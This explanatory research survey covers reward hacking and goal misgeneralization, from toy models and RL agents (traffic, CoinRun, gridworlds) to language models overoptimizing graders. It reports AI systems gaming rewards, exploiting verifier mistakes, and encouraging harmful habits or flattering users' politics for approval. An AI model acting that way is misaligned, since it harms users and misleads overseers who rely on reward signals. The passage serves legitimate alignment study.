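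The policy chooses option i with probability πᵢ and receives reward rᵢ. Each option has a parameter θᵢ that makes the option more likely as it rises. The training update is:

dθᵢ/dt = πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Here r̄ is the policy's current average reward. With two options, this reduces to dz/dt = p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₀), apart from a constant factor of 2.

Suppose a policy fails in 70% of attempts, succeeds in 20% by doing the task honestly, and succeeds in 10% by working out what the grader rewards. Failure earns 0 and both kinds of success earn 1, so the average reward is 0.3 and each success beats it by 0.7. The honest option receives an update of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, while the reward-seeking one receives only 0.07 because the policy tries it half as often. The honest option therefore pulls further ahead with every update. Geodesic proves that when two options are equally good, the one that started ahead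 always increases its ratio to the other, as long as the policy still sometimes does something worse. If the starting proportions were reversed, reward-seeking would pull ahead instead.

When two strategies earn different rewards, an early lead for the lower-reward strategy only delays the switch to the other. Geodesic considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks faithfully and also has a hack that always works, so the average rewards are 0.8 and 1. If the hack is rare at the start, the policy learns the faithful solution first. For example, if the policy uses the faithful solution in 20% of attempts, hacks in 5% and fails otherwise, the update is about 0.12 for the faithful solution and 0.04 for the hack. Once the policy uses the faithful solution in 95% of attempts and the hack in the other 5%, the average reward is 0.81. The faithful solution now scores slightly below average and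 the hack well above it, so training moves the policy towards the hack. With exact updates and unlimited time, training in this setup always ends at the highest reward.

Real training estimates each update from a limited sample of attempts, so chance affects the result. In Geodesic's simulations with small samples and large updates, policies that start from the same point can finish in very different places, depending on what they try in the first few steps. Some starting points that lead to the faithful solution under exact updates sometimes lead to the hack when the policy samples it early. Chance can also work in the other direction, because training can't strengthen a pattern from a batch that doesn't contain it. If a pattern has a probability of 0.01%, a batch of 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it.

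Geodesic also applies the model to motives. One motive leads to success both in training and in new situations, a second leads to success only in training, and a third is ineffective everywhere. The reward depends only on what the policy does, so the first two motives compete as two equally rewarded actions would, and whichever is more common at the start comes to dominate. The training curves are identical in every case and the difference appears only in new situations, so a developer could not tell from the average reward in training which motive dominates.

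The starting probability is therefore central to both toy models. For a language model, it depends largely on the text and examples the model learned from earlier. In *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training lets even an initially rare habit of reasoning about reward take over, given a skill gap and good transfer. Geodesic's model can't test that claim because it has only one task, and Geodesic lists an extension to many tasks as future work.

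No one has measured either model's parameters in a large training run. *Physics of RL* proposes small language-model experiments in which reasoning about reward gives a known advantage. Finetuning would first raise the starting probability of this reasoning, and training on one environment at a time would then show how fast each skill improves and how far it transfers. Training on increasingly large sets of environments would show whether reward-seeking can take over from a lower starting probability as the sets grow. If it can't, the predicted link between variety and reward-seeking would fail under conditions designed to produce it.

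## Network size and training variety in agents trained from scratch

Agents that learn a game or a control task from scratch start with random parameters, so training has no existing ideas about graders to strengthen. Experiments on these agents therefore can't test the toy models' predictions about reasoning. But researchers can retrain them many times with different network sizes or training levels and see how each change affects the trained agent's behavior.

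### Larger networks under a faulty reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of different sizes on rewards that were deliberately slightly wrong. They used four simulated environments:

- In a traffic simulation, the policy sets the acceleration of a few cars, while a standard model of human driving controls the others.
- In a pandemic simulation based on data from Austin, Texas, it raises, lowers or keeps the level of social-distancing rules each day.
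- In a medical simulation, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes.
- In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane along a river and shoots at enemies.

For each environment, Pan and colleagues wrote a true reward to represent the intended objective and one or more proxy rewards, making nine proxies in all. They trained each agent only on a proxy, then scored it on the true reward. Some proxies gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others measured the wrong quantity, such as average speed instead of commute time, or measured the right quantity in only part of the system.

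The researchers varied the width and depth of the networks. The largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment. They always made the critic the same size as the policy network, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of a larger policy from that of a better estimate of future reward.

| Environment | Fault in the proxy | True reward as networks grew |
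|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No drop |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Sudden drop |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Sudden drop |
| Pandemic | Too small a penalty for poor public health | No drop |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Sudden drop |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No drop |
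| Riverraid | Extra penalty for shooting | No drop |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces financial cost | Drop, but not a sudden one |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly at some network size while the proxy reward rose. Pan and colleagues call these sudden drops phase transitions, but whether they are real thresholds is debatable.

The clearest example is a motorway where cars join from a slip road. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slows the motorway traffic a little. Larger networks learned to stop their cars on the slip road and never merge. Suppose merging slows all 20 cars to 18 metres per second, while stopping one car lets the other 19 drive at 20. The average speed is then 18 with merging and 19 with one car stopped, so stopping the car earns a higher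 proxy reward. One of the researchers labelled the policies trained on this proxy by their true reward, and judged 7 of the 23 with a clear label to be problematic.

In the pandemic simulation, the proxy reward covered public health and the economy but left out political backlash against restrictions. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, before intensive-care wards showed much sign of an outbreak. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, so the policy scored better on the proxy. Pan and colleagues consider it worse because the public may resent strict rules when few people seem to be ill.

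The insulin result also depends on what the researchers chose as the true reward. Larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. At these prices, the larger networks' treatment cost more than it saved, but a patient who can afford the insulin might still prefer it.

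### What the size experiments leave open

Larger networks often exploit a faulty reward more fully, but Pan and colleagues measured only behaviour and reward, so their results don't show whether the networks represented the reward. In the traffic task, a habit of braking on the slip road is enough to produce the behaviour, whether or not the network represents average speed as something to increase. The policy receives only the position and speed of the cars it controls and of the cars directly in front of and behind them, with no information about the scoring.

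It also isn't clear that the smaller networks lacked the capacity for the exploit. Stopping a car seems no harder to compute than merging it into moving traffic. The smaller networks may have been able to represent the behaviour while training failed to find it, perhaps because larger networks are easier to train. Pan and colleagues define an agent's optimisation power as the effective range of policies it can search, which covers both limited capacity and failed training.

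A larger network can also serve the intended objective better when the proxy agrees with it. In one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded staying alive and penalised shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and scored points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the game continues, which earns a high proxy reward for surviving without shooting.

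Pan and colleagues also varied three other aspects of the agents:

- **Training steps.** In Riverraid, a proxy with too small a penalty for jerky movement at first improved together with the true reward. With further training, the proxy reward continued to rise while the true reward fell. Larger networks had produced no drop under a proxy with this fault, so longer training and greater size aren't interchangeable.
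- **Action resolution.** In the traffic simulation, the researchers rounded every acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed amount. Making that amount smaller gave the policy finer control. The proxy reward stayed roughly the same, but the true reward fell.
- **Observation fidelity.** In the pandemic simulation, more random testing gave the policy a more accurate picture of infections. The proxy reward again showed no clear change, while the true reward tended to fall slightly.

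Proxy reward barely increased in the last two results, so they don't fit the simple account in which a more capable agent gains proxy reward at the expense of the true objective. More likely, many policies earn about the same proxy reward, and finer control or better information lets the agent reach more of them. Training on the proxy doesn't favor the policies that also serve the intended objective.

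A proxy can cause these problems even if it usually agrees with the true reward. Pan and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two over 30 runs of each policy, using one checkpoint from the first 1% of training and one from when the proxy reward was highest. The correlation was lower at the later checkpoint but still high in most cases, including some where the true reward fell as networks grew. It was negative only for the merging cars with the speed proxy. A designer who checked the proxy against the true reward early in training would therefore often have found it satisfactory.

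Comparing a large network with a small one that humans have approved doesn't reliably reveal the problem either. The researchers built several detectors that measure how differently two policies act in the same situations. They scored each detector by how often it rates a problematic policy as more unusual than an acceptable one, so guessing gives 50%. The best detector on the pandemic task scored 88%, but it scored only 57% on the proxy that counts speed near the merge. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

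### What an agent learns when the reward is correct

Pan and colleagues gave their agents incorrect rewards, so better optimisation could lead away from the intended objective. In CoinRun, the reward is correct and the fault lies in the training levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels with different layouts. This variety taught the agents to handle obstacles and enemies in unfamiliar levels, but they still pursued the wrong goal.

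When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents became much more likely to collect a displaced coin at test time. Raising the percentage made this even more likely.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that had memory, and varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they appeared. Agents trained with the coin always at the very end earned almost the same test reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that they collected visible coins mostly by accident.

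In other environments, agents can rely on an imperfect proxy for longer. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then moved the cheese around within a region near that corner. The mouse kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large. This may be because heading for the corner still brings the mouse close to the cheese, so the mistake does little harm.

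Langosco and colleagues also tested what the CoinRun agent's critic had learned by giving it 950 images from different parts of levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates of future reward were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Position predicted reward well in the training levels because the coin was always beside the wall at the end.

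The policy had instead learned to move right. The researchers replaced the end wall with one that the character could pass through. If the policy had been pursuing what the critic valued, it should have stayed at the wall, where the critic's estimate was highest, but it went through and continued to the right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. So neither the policy nor the critic, which had learned to value the wall, had learned to pursue the coin.

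In CoinRun, the policy and the critic share most of their layers, yet the critic predicted reward from a feature that merely accompanied it, and the policy acted on a different feature. This weakens one reply to Richard Ngo's doubts about policies adopting reward as a goal, which is that a critic makes the concept of reward readily available. The evidence may not apply to language models, which can learn what graders are from text.

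### Why more training is not always more variety

Extra training can't teach an agent to prefer the coin if running right earns the same reward as seeking the coin in every level. A larger network doesn't solve this problem because it gets no more information about which behaviour the designers want. Size may still affect which of the policies that fit the reward an agent tends to learn, but these experiments don't show whether a larger network would favour the coin. Langosco and colleagues used one network architecture throughout, and Shah and colleagues leave the effect of scale to future work.

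Shah and colleagues show that the situations themselves matter, using a game on a 14-by-14 grid. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which earn no points but destroy a monster on contact. The grid starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The best strategy is to concentrate on shields while monsters remain, then switch to apples.

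The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps (train25, train100 and train200) and tested all of them on 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so train25 rarely saw a grid without them in training. In the 200-step test, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, after which train25 kept collecting shields it no longer needed. It collected more shields and fewer apples than train200, while train100 behaved almost identically to train200.

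All three agents had the same rules and starting objects. Each trained for at least 3 billion steps, by which time its performance had stopped improving, so more training of the same kind would probably not have helped train25. The longer episodes added experience of a grid without monsters, where collecting shields wastes time. Even in short episodes, train25 received points for apples and none for shields, so it had the information needed to tell them apart. But a policy that always preferred shields still performed well over 25 steps, so there was little selection pressure against it.

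Train25 collected fewer shields than an agent that always preferred them would have, so it also didn't learn the proxy in its purest form. Training can produce a policy somewhere between the proxy and the intended objective, in which case there may be no simple answer to which of the two it has learned.

An agent may fail to learn the objective behind its reward even when it receives that reward as an input. In another environment that Shah and colleagues studied, an agent must visit coloured spheres in a hidden order. It gains reward for each correct sphere, loses reward for each wrong one, and can observe the reward it has just received. During training, a partner that knew the order sometimes accompanied it, so the agent learned to follow the partner and remember the route. At test time, the researchers replaced this partner with one that always chose a wrong sphere. The agent kept following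 despite repeated penalties and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

This policy could have responded to the penalties by searching for the right order itself. But its training partner had never been wrong, so deviating from a partner had never increased its reward. Ngo's argument relies partly on policies usually being unable to observe their rewards. Here the policy could observe them and still didn't use them to correct its behaviour. Shah and colleagues report that the team that built the agent suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it learns to follow selectively.

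So the number of environments is a poor measure of variety for this purpose. The critical diversity in *Physics of RL* counts environments over which a habit can transfer, but thousands more CoinRun levels with the coin at the end would not separate reaching the coin from reaching the wall. These experiments show that the right kind of variety can correct a mistaken goal without changing the network's size. None of them varied network size and training variety together, so they can't establish which has the larger effect overall.

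### How rare the informative situations can be

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues formalize this reasoning in two theorems in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal, and C-distinguishing if at least one proxy-optimal policy falls more than C short of the best possible true return. An ordinary CoinRun level is non-distinguishing, while a level with the coin in the middle is usually distinguishing.

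Let α be the proportion of distinguishing levels in training and β the proportion in deployment. Scale the returns so that they lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that training stops at some policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. The theorem follows directly:

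If α ≤ ε, some policy comes within ε of the best training return but pursues the proxy optimally in deployment, where its true return is more than βC below the best possible.

For example, suppose that 1% of training levels are distinguishing and training stops within 2% of the best return. If every deployment level is distinguishing with C = 0.8, a policy could be nearly optimal in training and then lose more than 80% of the available return in deployment. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists, so training might still find a better one.

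The other theorem concerns regret, the difference between the best return possible in a level and the return a policy gets there. Ordinary training maximises average return over a fixed mixture of levels. Minimax regret training instead minimises a policy's regret on the mixture of levels where that regret is highest. In CoinRun, an adversary choosing levels to maximise regret would keep moving the coin until the agent learned to follow it.

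If the policy can observe which level it is in, some policy is optimal on every level and has zero regret. Any policy within ε of optimal on every level therefore has an average regret of at most ε on every mixture of levels, including the one in deployment. This holds however rare the distinguishing levels are in the original training mixture, because the adversary can choose them at any frequency.

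Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both approaches on three small maze games. In the first, the cheese is usually in the corner. In the second, it is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The third is a version of a game from Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent earns reward for opening chests and needs a key for each one. An agent trained with scarce keys learns to gather as many as possible, and it keeps doing so in levels where keys are plentiful and chests are scarce.

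In the corner game and the key game, agents given ordinary training didn't reliably pursue the true goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the mixture. In the dish game, about 1% was enough, and much longer training made the agents only slightly more robust. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough to prevent most of the problem in CoinRun, but they didn't test smaller non-zero percentages. The percentage needed therefore depends on the task, and in two of these games agents learned the wrong goal even though they regularly encountered levels that penalised it.

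The regret-based methods used rare levels more effectively. The simpler one stores levels where the agent seems to have high regret and trains on them repeatedly. A more flexible method, ACCEL, also edits the stored levels to produce similar ones. In the corner game, all the regret-based methods produced the intended behaviour when only 1% of the levels in the underlying mixture were distinguishing. With exact regret values, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every non-zero percentage tested, down to one level in 100,000.

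Exact regret can rarely be calculated, because that requires knowing the best possible return. A practical estimate compares the agent's latest return with the highest it has achieved in that level. This estimate failed in the key game, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. An agent that hoards keys seldom gets a high return by chance in a level with few chests, so its highest past return there is usually low too. The estimated regret is therefore too low in the levels where the agent most needs correction.

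These methods also need distinguishing levels and a grader that scores them correctly. ACCEL can create such levels if its edits can move the cheese, so it then works even when the original mixture contains none. But no choice of levels would fix the traffic reward, because the grader there rewards high average speed. An adversary that sought high regret under that reward would find situations where the policy earned too little proxy reward, and training on them would strengthen the exploit.

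### Limiting how hard an agent optimises

When the reward is wrong, another option is to limit how strongly the agent optimises it. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove that under certain conditions an agent with suitable limits can benefit from a very poor proxy. This result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns optimisation pressure, not network size.

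The agent starts with the policies that have the best expected true reward for someone who knows nothing specific about either the environment or the designer's preferences. Let P₀ give each of these policies the same probability, and let V₀ be their expected true reward. The agent knows the environment and can calculate the expected proxy reward U(π) of each policy π. It then chooses new probabilities P to maximise:

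λ · (average of U under P) − KL(P‖P₀)

KL(P‖P₀) measures how far P has moved from P₀, and λ is the optimisation pressure. The solution multiplies each policy's starting probability by e^(λU(π)) and rescales the results to sum to 1. At λ = 0, the agent stays at P₀. As λ grows, it concentrates on the starting policy with the highest proxy reward.

Suppose the agent starts with 100 policies. Of these, 49 are useless, with both a proxy reward and a true reward of 0, and 50 are good, with 0.8 on both. The last is an exploit with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of −1.

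| Optimisation pressure λ | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.90 | −0.14 |
| 30 | 0.98 | −0.80 |

Moderate pressure moves the agent from the useless policies to the good ones, and the exploit remains rare. Stronger pressure makes the exploit dominant, even though it earns only slightly more proxy reward than the good policies. When λ is small, the change in true reward is approximately λ times the covariance of the two rewards across the starting policies. Optimizing the proxy therefore raises true reward at first if the two rewards are positively correlated across those policies, but this correlation does not predict what happens under much greater pressure. Pan and colleagues observed a similar pattern when they trained for longer in Riverraid.

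The theorem limits the proxy to K bits of information about the true reward. For any K above zero, there is a proxy within this limit and a positive λ for which the expected true reward exceeds V₀. The result requires finite numbers of policies and outcomes, and a true reward that depends only on outcomes. There must also be some chance that the starting policies differ in how good they really are, because otherwise the agent would gain nothing by choosing among them.

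The theorem doesn't apply to every proxy. If a proxy is negatively correlated with the true reward, even gentle optimisation can be harmful. The theorem also doesn't specify which λ to use, and finding a good value by experiment would require some way to measure the true reward. This is a serious difficulty if the true reward falls as abruptly as it did in the traffic simulation, because the fall is hard to predict from the earlier trend.

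Marklund and colleagues also prove that if an agent without such limits fully maximises its proxy, its expected true reward falls below a chosen safety threshold unless the proxy contains a minimum amount of information about the true reward. They argue that in complex environments this amount would be impractically large. For the proof, they assume that the rewards of different outcomes, or of different groups of outcomes, are statistically independent. Real preferences have more structure, so a designer might be able to convey them with much less information.

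Both results assume an agent that knows its proxy and chooses policies by calculating how much proxy reward each will earn, so they can't explain how training produces such an agent. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that developers often stop training early and then deploy a network with fixed parameters, which may not explicitly optimise anything. However, the penalty for moving away from P₀ closely resembles one used in language-model training, where developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its state before reinforcement learning.

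## Policy size and reward exploitation in language models

The distance KL(P‖P₀) that limits the agent in Goldilocks' Law also measures how far training has moved a language model from its starting point. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used this distance in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* to track what happens as a language model gets more reward from an imperfect grader. They tested only two policy sizes, and later studies with more sizes have had conflicting results on whether larger policies exploit their graders more.

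### Selection pressure as a distance

Human ratings are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model stood for the intended objective. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers with preferences, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Each smaller model then scored a policy's answers, and the gold model scored the same answers.

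The researchers applied selection through reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers from the policy and keeps the one the grader scores highest, without changing the policy's parameters.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence gives both methods a common scale. If π₀ is the starting policy and π is the policy after selection, the divergence is:

KL(π‖π₀) = average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers y from π

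If every answer the policy gives after selection is ten times as likely as it was before, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats (3.3 bits).

Best-of-n sampling has an exact formula. Let u be the proportion of the starting policy's answers that score lower than a given answer, so that a median answer has u = 0.5. Keeping the best of n makes an answer n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the answers that survive gives:

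KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. Always answering from the top sixteenth would give a divergence of 2.77 nats. Best-of-16 diverges less because about 36% of the time none of the 16 answers falls in the top sixteenth. The divergence grows slowly with n, reaching 5.9 nats for 1,000 answers and 10 nats for 60,000.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score first rose and then fell, while the grader's own score went on rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted these curves to the change in gold score:

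Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

α describes the early gains and β describes how quickly further selection reduces them. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gold score peaks at a divergence of 6.25 nats and returns to its starting value at 25 nats. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well.

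KL divergence isn't directly comparable between reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence to produce a similar rise or fall in the gold score. Some changes to a policy also increase the divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold score, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour considerably. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend comparing divergences only within one method. They also found that penalising divergence during reinforcement learning worked like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

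### A larger policy, but no more exploitation

Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same grader. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, although the researchers had expected the larger policy to peak at a much smaller one. The gap between the grader's score and the gold score was also almost the same, which suggests that both policies exploited the grader to a similar extent. A second pair of runs with a larger grader gave similar results.

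This differs from what Pan and colleagues found in agents trained from scratch, where larger networks often exploited a faulty reward more. Gao and colleagues hypothesize that reinforcement learning may mostly reweight answers that the starting policy could already give. A larger policy would then start with better answers, but training wouldn't push it any harder toward exploiting faults in the grader. They compared only two policy sizes, which is too few to establish a trend.

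### When the grader is another language model

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained four policies, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, to write stories. The graders were 4-billion-parameter language models that compared two stories and picked the better one. Answer-Only graders gave their verdict immediately, while Thinking graders wrote out their reasoning first. A 32-billion-parameter model, trained to predict which stories had received more votes on Reddit, provided the gold ratings.

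Under the Thinking grader, the gold ratings of larger policies began to decline earlier. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached its highest gold rating around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, while the two smallest peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. The largest policy still reached the highest peak, so it would have scored best if each policy had been stopped at its peak. Under the Answer-Only grader, larger policies earned higher gold ratings and showed no such early decline, with the 8-billion-parameter policy peaking at step 450.

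The difference may come from training rather than from the written reasoning, because the researchers trained the Thinking graders by reinforcement learning and the Answer-Only graders by imitation of correct verdicts. The gold model was itself an Answer-Only model from the same family, so it may have missed the same faults as the Answer-Only graders. In one Answer-Only run with a 4-billion-parameter policy, 94% of the stories at the gold peak began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of run, it chose the Answer-Only story in 42, which is close to chance. The lack of a decline could therefore mean that the policy was exploiting a fault that the gold model couldn't detect.

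A more accurate grader may matter more than the size of the policy. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a good answer should meet, and a language model called the verifier decided which criteria the policy had met. Three stronger models from different companies formed a reference panel. The researchers then calculated:

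exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects ÷ weight of all newly credited criteria

A criterion is newly credited if the verifier accepts it at one checkpoint but didn't accept it 25 updates earlier. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier on medical questions, the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points for policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the rate for the smallest policy stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

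The exploitation rate is the proportion of new credits that are undeserved, so one policy could collect twice as many undeserved credits as another at the same rate. The rate can also rise because a policy has already met most of the criteria it can, leaving the verifier's mistakes as the main source of new credit. Still, with this weak verifier, the proportion of new credits that were deserved was not higher for a policy more than four times as large.

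### When size protects and when it does the opposite

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three environments. A language model played the users and rewarded each reply according to how satisfied the user would be. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they preferred replies that would harm them in the long run. The chat model could earn high reward by giving these users what they wanted, but it could also score well with a kind, personal and safe reply.

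A separate model rated how harmful each reply was. The researchers measured exploitation as the largest difference during training between the ratings for gameable users and those for other users. They compared it with model size using a rank correlation, which is +1 if exploitation always increases with size and −1 if it always decreases.

| Environment | How the policy can recognise gameable users | Exploit | Correlation with size |
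|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy Talk | The prompt describes their character | Encouraging a harmful habit | −0.84 |
| Action Advice | They write as if seeking approval | Encouraging a harmful act they haven't tried before | +0.81 |
| Political Question-Answer | They write as if committed to an ideology | Agreeing with their politics | +0.72 |

Therapy Talk and Action Advice involve similar requests but gave different results, so Eshuijs and colleagues changed Action Advice one feature at a time to find out why. Telling the policy that it was a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation. Adding explicit descriptions of vulnerable users had an unreliable effect. When the researchers also removed the differences in writing style, the correlation came close to the one in Therapy Talk. The larger models seem to respond more strongly to a clear reason for caution, but they also seem better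 at noticing subtle signs that a user wants approval.

Size itself doesn't explain why larger chat models exploited gameable users less in Therapy Talk. The researchers trained two models with 7 billion parameters that had received no chat or safety training, and these exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chat models did. Chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. Safety training had apparently made their harmful replies so rare that reinforcement learning had few to strengthen.

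That protection can fail later in training. A chat model with 4 billion parameters did not increase its exploitation during the first half of its run, but then exploited the reward more than the two smallest models in its family did. Each run lasted only 300 steps and used 600 training examples, so a longer run might have weakened the protection in larger models too.

### Strategies the policy never tries

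Exploitation can also persist because the policy rarely tries anything better. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) made a text version of AI Safety Gridworlds, a 2017 collection of small games. In some games, the reward the agent observes differs from a hidden score for the behaviour its designers want. The prompt shows the grid and lists the available actions, but doesn't explain the goal or the reward.

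Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. At all four sizes, that reward rose, but the hidden score failed to improve and sometimes fell. The researchers attribute this to the models' competence at the start of training, since a model that already has a fairly rewarding strategy keeps using it and never discovers the safe one. The problem remained when they used prompts that encouraged exploration, rewarded more varied actions or assigned credit to individual moves more precisely. In Geodesic's toy model, strategies that are common at the start have a similar advantage.

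The evidence is weakest for the largest model. Çağatan and Zhao trained it with three random seeds only in the two games where the observed reward and the hidden score are the same. Their budget limited its runs in the other two games, where the two can differ.

They also tested larger models without training them on the games, including two versions of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters each. In Boat Race, where the agent should complete laps of a track, the version trained to reason at length completed laps and had an average hidden score of 48, while the second version scored −9. Telling the second version to complete laps raised its score to 22. Parameter count can't explain the difference between two models of the same size, so a study that compares models from different families or with different training methods may attribute too much to size.

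### Equal steps are not equal selection pressure

Most of these studies train every policy for the same number of steps, but a larger policy may learn more from each one. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. For a model with N parameters, they fitted its proportion of wrong answers L to the amount of training X, measured in either data or compute:

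log L = −k(N) · log X + E(N)

k(N) = K/(1 + N₀/N)

E(N) sets the starting level, and k(N) is the learning efficiency, which increases with model size but approaches a limit K. The gains became small beyond 32 billion parameters. The same formulas fitted a second model family.

Small differences in k can have large effects. Suppose k is 0.05 for a small policy and 0.10 for a large one. To reduce its errors by a fifth, the large policy needs about 9 times as much training as it has had so far, while the small one needs about 87 times as much. The large policy has therefore responded much more to the reward after the same number of steps.

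Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, observed the same tendency in agents that use search tools to plan trips. Larger models improved faster and reached higher final scores. Under one reward, the success rate was 33% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 63% for one with 7 billion. If the reward has a fault, a policy that learns faster may also find it sooner, without being any more inclined to exploit it.

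A difference in learning speed could explain why the 8-billion-parameter story writer declined at step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter one at step 320. If both policies follow the same curve at different speeds, their peaks should line up when plotted against KL divergence. The available records aren't enough to test this, because Raychev and colleagues have only smoothed or incompletely documented KL values for their runs. Learning speed also doesn't explain why the early decline is absent under the Answer-Only grader, unless policies need more than 460 steps to reach that grader's faults or the gold model can't detect them.

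Gao and colleagues' results complicate the correction. After the same number of steps, their larger policy had a lower KL divergence than the smaller one. By that measure, it was under less selection pressure, even though Tan and colleagues would expect it to learn more. The two findings are compatible if a larger policy can gain reward with a smaller change to its answers, but they come from different tasks, and nobody has tested this explanation across these experiments.

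Giving every policy the same compute creates a different problem, because a larger policy uses more compute per step and therefore sees less data. Tan and colleagues found that, for this reason, their 32-billion-parameter model was initially ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one at equal compute. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, studied the trade-off between model size and data in game-playing agents trained from scratch. The best model size, measured by the computation spent on each frame, grew roughly as total compute to the power 0.43 or 0.44. With ten times the compute, the best model would therefore be about 2.7 times as large and train on about 3.7 times as much experience.

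That trend briefly reversed in the game Craftax, where a larger model was ahead at 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, behind at 3 × 10¹⁴ and ahead again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the agents were switching from fighting enemies to entering a dungeon at the middle budget. Replacing one skill with another didn't require much extra capacity, so the smaller model benefited from training on more data. Comparing sizes only at that budget would have led to the wrong conclusion about the general trend.

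| What the comparison holds equal | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|
| Training steps | Larger policies often learn more from each step |
| Compute | Larger policies see less data |
| KL divergence | Equal distances can involve very different changes in behaviour |
| Grader's score | Larger policies often start with higher scores, so they may need less training to reach the same one |

The training method can also favour one model size. Wu and colleagues found that an algorithm designed to encourage exploration raised their smallest model's success rate from 30% to 38% but lowered their largest model's from 63% to 58%. The best reward design also changed with size. Using one algorithm and one reward for every policy keeps the experiment simple but doesn't guarantee that they are all equally well trained.

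A better experiment would train policies of each size several times, tune the training settings for each size, and compare exploitation at matched values of both KL divergence and the grader's score. None of these studies does all of this. Their results are good evidence that the effect of size depends on the grader and the task, but they don't show how much exploitation extra capacity would cause by itself.

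### What exploitation reveals about modelling the grader

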